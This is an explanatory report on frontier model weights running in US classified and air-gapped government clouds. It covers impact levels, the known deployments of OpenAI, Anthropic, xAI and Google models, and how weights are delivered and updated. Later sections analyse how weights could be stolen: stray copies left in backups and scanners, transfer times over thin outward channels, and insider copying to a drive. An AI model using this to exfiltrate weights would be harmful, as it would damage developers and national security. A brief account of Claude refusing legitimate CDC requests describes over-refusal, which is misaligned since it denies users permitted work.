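# Frontier model weights in government classified and air-gapped clouds

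## Classified clouds, air gaps and model weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Most people reach such models over the internet, through data centres that the developer (the company that trained the model) owns or rents. Since 2024, copies have also run on computer systems that the United States government reserves for classified information and keeps disconnected from the internet. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the eight. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still settling their contracts on the day of the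 announcement.

To run a proprietary model in a classified or air-gapped cloud, someone has to copy its weights onto machines that the developer may be unable to reach.

### What a copy of the weights is

A large language model is a fixed series of arithmetic operations on a very large set of numbers. Engineers choose the operations, called the architecture. Training sets the numbers, called the weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. A computer can then run the finished model without the developer's involvement. It turns the user's text into numbers, runs them through the operations together with the weights, and produces a prediction of what comes next.

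RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how an attacker might steal weights and what they could then do with them. To use the weights, the attacker would also need computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are long out of date and prices have changed since, but weights are worth stealing because they cost so much more to make than to use.

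Weights are also a distinct set of files that an organisation can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes; at two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. RAND says this size helps defenders because terabytes leaving over a network are easier to notice, but two terabytes also fit on a portable drive.

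Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A bank can replace a stolen password so that the old one stops working, but a developer cannot disable stolen weights. The thief can run them for as long as he has the chips to do so, and can make more copies at almost no cost. Because the original file stays in place, the developer may not even learn of the theft. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

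A developer that runs its own model can log what users ask, refuse some requests, close accounts and replace the model with a corrected version. Anyone else who holds the weights can run the model without these controls, whether they are a thief or a government agency that holds the weights lawfully. A contract with the agency therefore has to set any limits that the developer can no longer enforce technically.

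### Classification levels and cloud authorisations

American terms dominate the subject because most of the public evidence is American. The US government classifies sensitive information at three main levels, which the broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Controlled unclassified information ranks below these levels, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard it. Some intelligence is also designated sensitive compartmented information, which people may read only if an agency has admitted them to the relevant compartment, whatever clearance they hold.

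*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, however trustworthy she is.

For cloud computing the Pentagon has a separate scale. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains it, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is the place to look up what each step permits. There are four Impact Levels, with the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 6:

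- Impact Level 2 (IL2) covers public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity. The provider may serve anyone else from the same cloud, and users reach it over the internet.
- IL4 covers controlled unclassified information.
- IL5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, together with unclassified national security systems, a category for systems that serve military or intelligence purposes. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* is an example of a commercial provider's clearance at this level.
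- IL6 covers classified information up to Secret.

Requirements become much stricter between IL5 and IL6. At IL5 the cloud must serve only government customers, but DISA's guide is inconsistent about how separate it must be. In one passage DISA accepts separation by software, while in another, which it has marked for revision, it requires separate hardware from outside tenants. At IL6 the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use and house it in a building the government has approved for classified work. The environment must be closed, including the systems the provider's own engineers use to manage the machines. DISA still expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, which presumably makes it easier to bring over a model that already runs there.

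Two officials must approve a cloud service before it can hold government data. DISA's authorising official first grants a provisional authorisation, which covers a specific cloud service rather than the company that provides it. The official responsible for the mission then accepts the remaining risk by issuing an authorisation to operate. A software product that runs on another company's cloud inherits some of that cloud's compliance but needs its own provisional authorisation. An AI service may therefore not have IL6 authorisation even if the cloud it runs on does.

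An Impact Level grades the information that an agency stores and processes. A model on an IL6 system gets IL6 protection because of the documents on that system. DISA did not design the scale to measure how much harm the theft of the model would do.

DISA's public 2025 guide sets requirements for cloud providers only up to Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers Secret data. For more highly classified data, DISA refers readers to the cloud services of the intelligence agencies, which accredit systems for Top Secret data themselves. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement mentions "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The guide does not define that level or list its requirements.

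### The networks

The Pentagon's everyday unclassified network, NIPRNet, gives its users access to the internet. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to Secret. An archived DISA page, *Network Services (NS)*, calls it the department's largest interoperable command-and-control data network. Its users must have a Secret clearance and a need to know the information, as the DoD Inspector General noted in 2019. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries Top Secret and compartmented information.

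JWICS connects military bases, intelligence sites and other local networks, and Federal News Network reported in 2024 that it had more than one million users worldwide. DISA's list of customers for an IL6 cloud includes military offices on SIPRNet, other federal agencies, the Secret networks of mission partners, and contractors who operate Secret systems.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet or less secure networks. An air-gapped system can be a single computer in a locked room, but it can also be a network with many users. Microsoft used the term when it put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) quotes William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, as saying that the model was on a special network that only the US government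 could reach. About 10,000 people could in theory use it.

Files are also moved across the air gap, and model weights have to be moved in a similar way. The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer told a conference that his agency develops software on an unclassified system and then delivers it to Secret and Top Secret networks (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Giving a million people access to a model does not give them access to its weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require reading its weights, because users can send and receive text through an interface that never exposes the files. A large network does increase the number of people and machines from which an attack on the server behind that interface could begin.

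### Four arrangements

Press reports use "classified cloud", "secure cloud" and "air-gapped" for at least four different set-ups.

| Arrangement | Whose building | Who runs the machines | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-only cloud | The cloud provider's | The provider's staff | The internet, and NIPRNet through guarded gateways |
| Classified region | Usually the provider's, with a government clearance for the site | The provider's cleared staff | A classified network such as SIPRNet; no internet |
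| Government-owned machine | The government's, or space that it leases and controls | Government staff or a contractor | Whatever the owner allows: an unclassified network, a classified one, or none |
| Air-gapped appliance | The customer's | The customer, or a contractor on site | None to the vendor or the internet; sometimes the customer's own internal network |

A government-only cloud differs from a commercial cloud mainly in that it excludes other customers. Before DISA authorises one at IL4 or IL5, its assessors examine how the management systems connect to the provider's corporate network, so some connection is evidently possible. They also check that the service would keep working if the Pentagon cut itself off from the internet in a conflict. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own chat platform, had 1.3 million users by May 2026, according to the War Department. As of April, it handled only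 unclassified work, so its popularity is not evidence about models on classified systems.

A classified region is a group of data centres separate from the commercial cloud and approved for Secret or Top Secret data. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such service, Azure Government Secret, as having three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to SIPRNet, and a staff of cleared US citizens. A company owns the machines and employs the people who run them. The government controls who may enter and what the region may connect to.

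With a government-owned machine, such as a national laboratory's supercomputer, the agency also has the hardware. DISA allows either the government or a contractor to operate the system in this arrangement. It also allows a hybrid in which the Pentagon orders a copy of a company's commercial cloud, has it built on a military base and dictates how the contractor runs it.

An air-gapped appliance is a rack or cluster that runs a vendor's cloud software on the customer's premises with no network connection to the vendor. It can be small enough for a field site. The vendor often supplies the hardware too, but cannot log in remotely to see what the appliance is doing. Someone has to carry or transfer updates in as files.

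These distinctions are less clear in real systems, and a building's address does not reliably show who controls it. Under DISA's definitions, commercial office space that the Pentagon leases and controls counts as Pentagon premises. A shipping container full of a cloud company's servers can also count if it is parked beside a military data centre and plugged into the centre's network. A locked cage inside a commercial data centre can count as "virtually" on the Pentagon's premises if its equipment serves only the Pentagon and the military's network extends into the cage.

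### From training cluster to analyst

Most deployments involve four parties: the developer that trained the model, the host that operates the machines it runs on, the integrator that builds it into a government system, and the agency whose staff use it. A 2024 deal between Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Palantir illustrates these roles. Anthropic trained its model, Claude, outside any classified network. A finished copy of the weights went into classified infrastructure, where AWS supplied the cloud services and Palantir, a defence software contractor, supplied the platform through which officials used the model.

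When an analyst types a question into a system of the type German describes, the integrator's software first searches the documents she has permission to read. It passes the relevant extracts and the question to the model, and the answer appears on her screen. She has no direct access to the weights, and her question does not change them. Chappell similarly said that the model in Microsoft's system could read files but not learn from them.

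The same machines hold the developer's secret weights and the agency's secret documents. As long as nobody trains the model further, the weights contain nothing from the documents. But German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data, and a user with the right prompts might be able to extract classified material from the resulting weights.

One organisation may fill more than one of the four roles. Google both develops models and operates a cloud, whereas Microsoft hosted a model that OpenAI had developed. An agency that runs a model on its own supercomputer is its own host and may do without an integrator. Not every model on a classified network needs protection from theft. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the May 2026 agreements included open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones. RAND observes that once a developer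 has published a model's weights, guarding a particular copy of them has no value.

Two questions remain open for proprietary weights. The first is who controls the copy when one company trained the model, another runs the machines, and an agency decides who may enter the building and what leaves it. The second is whether the copy is safer in a classified cloud than in the developer's own data centres. Clearances, guards and the lack of an internet connection ought to make it harder to steal, but it is still an additional copy that the developer may not be able to monitor.

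## Which frontier models run on classified systems

US classified systems have run models from at least three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to a Pentagon official, xAI. Google has authorisation for its Gemini models and says they are available at the Secret and Top Secret levels, but it does not name any agency that uses them there.

The evidence varies because companies publicise deployments at different stages. An announcement may mean only that two parties have agreed to install a model later, and an authorised service may still have no users. Use is confirmed only when someone in a position to know says the model is running. That statement is stronger evidence when it comes from the agency that runs the machines than from the company that sells the model.

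### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified regions

Microsoft started work in 2022 on a version of an OpenAI model that could run without the internet. Manson reported that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The GPT-4 model went live on 2 May 2024, before the intelligence agencies had tested or accredited it. Microsoft's Chappell said it was already answering questions. His statement is good evidence that the weights were on the isolated machines, but not that analysts were using them for intelligence work. Neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to requests for comment.

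The model ran in Microsoft's Azure Government Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Authorisation followed in January 2025, more than eight months after the launch. It covered Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and 25 other products. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) lists GPT-4o as one of the models available and cites Intelligence Community Directive 503, the rule under which intelligence agencies accredit their systems. The authorisation also covered a service that lets agencies run open-source models or their own.

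Azure OpenAI Service was authorised for Top Secret data before Secret data. DISA authorised it for Secret data at IL6 in early February 2025, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, also names Palantir as an early adopter of the service in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. This is a vendor's description of a customer, and it does not identify any agency using the models through Palantir.

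If Microsoft runs the same model at both levels, it needs at least one copy of the weights in each cloud, in addition to the commercial copies.

### Claude on Palantir and Amazon Web Services

Claude reached classified systems in November 2024. Anthropic and Palantir jointly announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models had become available that month in Palantir's AI Platform. The models ran in an environment for which Palantir held IL6 accreditation, using SageMaker, AWS's service for running machine-learning models. The companies offered the models to defence and intelligence agencies but named no specific agency.

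In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of Claude models it had built only for US national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often than the commercial ones when given classified material. They are also said to be better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic says it put them through the same safety testing as its other models. It does not explain how it produced the differences, but the term "custom models" suggests further training. If so, Claude Gov has its own weights, and anyone who stole them would get a model that Anthropic has never offered to the public.

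Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed Claude Gov, but it did not give a classification level. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could operate in Top Secret environments, which does not establish that they were already running there.

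The following month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. The contracts do not show that a model was running anywhere. Anthropic said in its own announcement, however, that Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir, and that Claude Gov ran on AWS infrastructure for agencies across the national security community. Anthropic also planned to develop prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Defense Department data, but it did not say whether any of the data would be classified.

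### The agreements of May 2026

The eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. OpenAI and Google develop proprietary frontier models, and SpaceX is presumably on the list because of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services. NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection are probably the open-source suppliers that the Pentagon's Emil Michael mentioned.

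The War Department wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7. The announcement named no models, machines or dates, so it is evidence only of a plan. The department wanted several suppliers at once, which it justified as a way to avoid depending on any one of them. If the companies carry out the plan, weights from more developers will be stored on classified networks.

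Four months later, Michael gave the first details of use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them much better than Anthropic's models, and that they found Grok much faster than both. Michael was answering questions about the military's classified systems, so his remarks are fair evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models were running on them by September 2026. He did not say which versions were running, at what classification level or in whose cloud.

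Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on one model, meaning Claude. DISA had authorised Azure OpenAI Service for Secret data in February 2025 and Google's air-gapped cloud by May 2025. If Michael is right, the military made little use of either on its classified systems. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was defending the switch to several suppliers, but his remark suggests that an authorised service may not have been deployed.

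The same product names appear on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chat platform. Gemini was the first model there after the platform launched in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for IL5. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

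### The move away from Claude

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems.

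On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move to other models was complete. He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had switched months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users, contracts or something else. In October a department spokesperson told MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

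These statements are the best evidence that the military had depended on Claude for classified work. Until 2026, most of the public claims came from Anthropic and its partners, which were selling the product. Michael was in a legal fight with Anthropic and had no reason to flatter it. The dates also show how slowly a large organisation gives up a model that contractors have built into its systems. Even with an order from the secretary, the Pentagon took about eight months to stop using Claude.

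The spokesperson's statement is about use, and an agency can stop using a model without deleting its weights. The statement also covers only the Pentagon. Anthropic had said that agencies across the national security community were running Claude Gov, and some of those agencies, such as the CIA, are outside the Pentagon.

The Pentagon could still change course. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. The argument over limits also continued after the change of supplier. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon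 contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.

During the migration, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tested another Anthropic model, Mythos, against highly sensitive government systems, an unnamed US official said in June 2026. Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Neither account establishes where Mythos ran, so the test is not evidence that its weights have ever been on a classified network. Anthropic could have given the agencies a copy of the weights,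 or the agencies could have sent material to a model on Anthropic's servers.

### OpenAI's o3 on a government supercomputer

The clearest case of a frontier model on a government-owned machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", one of its reasoning models, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine.

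Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Its parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, said the same in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The laboratory operates the hardware and has identified the model, the machine and the type of network, which neither Microsoft's nor Palantir's customers have done. It did not give the network's classification level.

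Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor suited to AI. The laboratory ranked it the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Its planned work on the classified network includes research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

OpenAI's o3 weights seem to have been on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, for about three months before it joined the classified network. A Vox article, quoted at length in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked briefcases in May 2025. Scientists at first used the model for a wide range of research, and demand was overwhelming. In August the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network so that weapons researchers could use it, which cut off a number of the scientific projects.

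### Gemini on air-gapped hardware

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that can run outside the company's commercial data centres, either connected to Google or air-gapped, on anything from one server to hundreds of racks. In April 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Gemini would come to the product, with a public preview from the third quarter of that year. However, the same post described Gemini as already available on the air-gapped version, which was authorised for US Secret and Top Secret work. Google may have supplied government customers before the public preview, but the post does not explain the discrepancy.

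In May the company announced that it had received IL6 authorisation from the Pentagon. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that its state-of-the-art Gemini models were "available now at IL6 and TS". Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which the company last reviewed in April 2026, supports the IL6 claim. It lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services that the authorisation covers, but doesn't give version numbers. For Top Secret, the underlying platform is authorised, but the evidence that Gemini runs on it is Google's own statement.

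Google uses the term "air-gapped" for two products, which causes some confusion about where its models can run. The "air-gapped appliance" is a small unit that soldiers can carry in a rugged case. Palmer lists translation, speech-to-text and text recognition among its features, but not Gemini. The authorised Gemini models belong to the larger air-gapped cloud, which Palmer says Google itself manages, either in its own data centres or at forward locations. Google therefore probably both develops and hosts the models for some US customers, with its staff running machines that are disconnected from its own network.

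Singapore has the best-documented deployments of this kind outside the United States. When Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version, the early adopters included three Singaporean government bodies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Two do security work. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies belongs to the defence ministry, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency serves the police and other domestic security services. SC Media does not report whether they use Gemini on classified data. Google also offered a preview of the connected version, so some adopters' systems may not be air-gapped.

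British intelligence was publicly less enthusiastic when Microsoft launched its isolated GPT-4. The Stack, a technology publication, reported that in April 2024 the chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called language models "a really sketchy technology for analysts". He was judging the models of that time, and his remark does not show what GCHQ has installed since.

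### The deployments side by side

| Model | Host | Form | Level | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, later GPT-4o | Microsoft | Classified region | Top Secret | Live May 2024, authorised January 2025 | Strong that it was running; no agency named as a user |
| OpenAI models through Azure | Microsoft | Classified region | Secret (IL6) | Authorised February 2025 | Strong for authorisation; use rests on Microsoft's mention of Palantir |
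| Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir, on AWS | Classified region | Secret (IL6) | From November 2024; Pentagon use over by October 2026 | Strong; a Pentagon official confirms reliance on Claude, though not the versions |
| Claude Gov | AWS | Classified region | Top Secret, according to an unnamed source | By June 2025 | Moderate; Anthropic reports use but names no agency |
| ChatGPT and Grok on Maven | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Classified, level not stated | By September 2026 | Fairly strong for use; one official's remarks |
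| Products of the eight companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | IL6 and "IL7" | Announced May 2026 | A plan |
| OpenAI o3 | Los Alamos | Government-owned machine | Classified, level not stated | Confirmed August 2025 | Very strong; the laboratory and its parent agency both confirm it |
| Gemini Pro and Flash | Google, or the customer | Air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud | Secret (IL6); Top Secret by Google's account | By May 2025 | Strong for IL6 authorisation; no US agency named as a user |
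| Gemini in Singapore | Not disclosed | Google Distributed Cloud, probably the air-gapped version | Not stated | Not stated | Moderate for adoption; none for classified use |

### New capacity

Los Alamos planned to open two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026, according to the Vox article. One would be for weapons research and the other for less classified science, which would let the laboratory resume some of the work it lost when Venado moved.

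Commercial hosts are also entering the market. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large developers, announced in July 2026 that it would work with Leidos, a defence contractor, to run its cloud for intelligence and defence agencies. The machines would be in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed, accredited rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. CoreWeave would provide the computing platform, and Leidos would provide accreditation, security architecture and cyber operations. The two companies want to let agencies train models as well as run finished ones, and to link the central cloud to disconnected units in the field. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), they had not yet signed definitive agreements, and CoreWeave said the timing would depend on federal budgets. If the plan goes ahead, a developer whose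 model runs on this cloud may have to trust two more companies with its weights.

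## How weights are moved in, replaced and removed

Journalists appear to have described only one delivery of frontier weights to a government site, that of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025, and only in a single sentence. In Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Joshua Keating reported that armed security accompanied the OpenAI representative who carried the locked metal briefcases. Keating visited the laboratory eight months later, so he did not see the delivery, but he interviewed Gary Grider, its director for high-performance computing, and several of its AI managers.

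Neither Los Alamos National Laboratory nor OpenAI seems to have published its own account of how the model was moved onto Venado. The laboratory's August 2025 announcement describes the model and the machine but not the transfer. OpenAI has written only that it "has deployed advanced reasoning models" on Venado. *The knowledge issue* (2026), the spring issue of one of the laboratory's magazines, reports that OpenAI models began running there "about a year ago", which fits a delivery in May.

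A newsletter essay, *The classified frontier* (2026), retells the story and adds that OpenAI had to carry the weights because Venado was on a classified, air-gapped network. Keating's dates make this doubtful, since they put the move to a secure network in August, three months after the delivery. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's August announcement dated the move only to "earlier this year", so Venado may already have been on the classified network when the briefcases arrived. Keating also describes the laboratory's computers as cut off from the wider internet, which would be reason enough to carry a drive. Or OpenAI may have preferred not to send its weights over any network.

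A drive connected to a classified system normally takes on that system's classification, and nobody may then remove it without a review. If Venado was still unclassified at the time, the representative could have copied the files and taken the drives home. If it was already classified, the drives probably stayed at the laboratory or were shredded. Nobody has said publicly whether Venado was classified by then.

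### Preparing the files

No developer or agency has published its full procedure for delivering a frontier model. But classified systems have standard steps for taking in software, and weights are files like any others.

The developer's engineers start by exporting the model. A large model is usually split into dozens or hundreds of files, which are packaged with a configuration file, a table for turning text into numbers, and the program that runs the model. The engineers may also convert the weights to suit the host's chips, for example by storing each number less precisely. Each conversion writes another complete set of weights to disk, so the first stray copies can be left on the developer's own server, where the engineers built the package.

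Next they encrypt the package and send the key separately, so that if a courier loses the package, whoever finds it can't read the data. It isn't known whether OpenAI did this for Los Alamos. Keating mentions locks and armed security, but these wouldn't stop someone who got hold of the drive from reading the data on it.

The engineers also compute a hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The developer lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the files since the developer signed the list. The check does not detect whether anybody copied them.

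Unless a courier takes the drives straight to the machine, the package then goes to an unclassified staging server owned by the host or the integrator. Their administrators check the hashes and hold the files until the classified side is ready. A second copy can easily remain here, because organisations back up their servers automatically. An overnight backup may copy the package to other disks or tapes, and that copy remains after an administrator deletes the staging folder.

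Staff working in the classified environment need clearances. Anthropic, for example, holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. The Pentagon granted the clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer with such a clearance could send its own staff to install a model; otherwise it would have to hand the files to the host.

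### Crossing to the classified side

An organisation can bring files onto a classified network on a carried drive or through a cross-domain transfer, a controlled movement between networks of different classification. With a drive, an authorised person scans it on a stand-alone computer, then copies the files across. A cross-domain transfer uses a device between the two networks that passes only files of approved types that meet its checks. Some of these devices include a data diode, a fibre link that can carry light into the classified network but not back out, because the classified end has a receiver and no transmitter.

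The scan looks for malicious code. Weights should be pure numbers, but one common format for storing them, Python's pickle, can also hold instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. Newer formats hold only numbers and labels. The scanner cannot inspect encrypted data, so someone has to decrypt the package before or during the scan, and a readable copy of the weights may then exist on a computer used only to check files. Copies can also remain in the scanner's quarantine folder, in the transfer system's temporary storage and on the drive.

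Scanning the weights cannot show how a model will behave, so officials can learn this only by running it. Nobody can read through a trillion numbers and find a tendency to give bad advice on one subject. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government, in its litigation with Anthropic, had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

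### How long a transfer takes

OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters (individual weights) o3 has. For example, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would occupy 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Route | Speed | Time for 1.05 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast data-centre link | 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes |
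| Office network | 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Thin channel | 1 megabit a second | 97 days |
| Very thin channel | 10 kilobits a second | about 27 years |
| Portable solid-state drive | 500 megabytes a second | 35 minutes, plus the journey |

At two bytes per parameter all of these times double.

Moving weights in is easy because everyone involved wants the transfer to happen. The host can provide a fast link, schedule the transfer overnight and repeat it if a hash does not match. A thief sending the same file out has to avoid notice. If the only link is a diode that points inward, he cannot use it. If the network has an outward channel, officials probably built it for reports and messages, and he has to hide his traffic among those. At 1 megabit a second, he would have to go undetected for more than three months. Rounding each number in the file to half a byte would shorten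 this to 49 days, but it would somewhat reduce the model's quality and require computing time on the machines he is stealing from. A partial copy would be of little use to him, since a model with half its layers missing produces nonsense.

Low-bandwidth channels are a good defence against remote attackers, but they don't stop an administrator with access to the storage. He could copy the weights to a drive in about half an hour, though he would still need to get it past the guards. The Los Alamos delivery moved weights in the other direction, and a complete frontier model fitted into hand luggage.

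### Loading, testing and first use

After the files are transferred to the classified side, the host's administrators copy them to storage there. When the model starts, the software spreads the weights across the memory of many chips. Each running copy of a 1.05-terabyte model needs at least eleven chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice because the chips must also hold the users' text. A busy service runs several copies at once.

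Copies of the weights on disk remain after the power goes off, unlike those in memory. Operators often cache the weights on each machine's drive so that a crashed server can restart without fetching a terabyte over the network. Classified systems also have backups. Vox described a robotic library at Los Alamos that stores nuclear data on magnetic tapes. There is no evidence that o3 is on any of those tapes, but a backup system that copies everything will include the weights unless an administrator excludes them.

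Government testing usually requires the model to be in a classified environment already, because the most useful questions are classified. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4, for example, spent more than eight months on a government-only network before it had approval for government data.

Testers can run a fixed set of prompts on a new model and compare its answers with the developer's to check that the installation works. They can ask about classified subjects, which the developer could not test, and count wrong answers and refusals. They can also try to make the model reveal documents that a particular user may not see. If the agency uses a separate test system, that system needs its own copy of the weights. Developers sometimes take part. For the nuclear laboratories, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with clearances. Neither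 OpenAI nor the laboratories have published test results for Venado.

The authorisation to operate comes next and normally covers a system or service, so it may outlast the model version that the testers examined. Google's compliance document lists no version numbers for Gemini, which suggests that Google can update the model under the same authorisation. Agencies can still insist on testing each version, but the public documents do not show how often they do.

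Once o3 is in use, its weights stay on Venado. Researchers access the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

### Replacement

A deployed model is static, and the developer cannot change it remotely. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once it is in a national security system. To upgrade an agency's Claude model, Anthropic has to deliver new files, and the agency or its contractors have to install them.

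An update normally replaces the whole set of weights. Further training slightly changes most of the numbers in a model, so a file that lists only the changes may be nearly as large as the model itself. A smaller alternative is an adapter, a set of extra weights that engineers train separately and add to the original ones. An adapter one per cent the size of the example model would take up 10.5 gigabytes and cross a 10-gigabit link in under ten seconds. It would also be of little use to a thief who lacks the original model. But an adapter cannot turn one generation of model into the next, and even a small one can change behaviour enough to make the old test results unreliable.

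The host can fix some faults without new weights, by editing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation or by changing the filters around it. This works when the host can see the fault and knows how to fix it. A fault in the training itself remains until the next delivery of weights.

An agency might need a correction because the model refuses some of its requests, as happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The court didn't explain what Anthropic changed. When a customer reports such a problem on a commercial service, the developer can correct it directly. Users on a classified network may be unable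 to show the developer the prompts that failed, and any correction to the weights has to be packaged, transferred and tested again.

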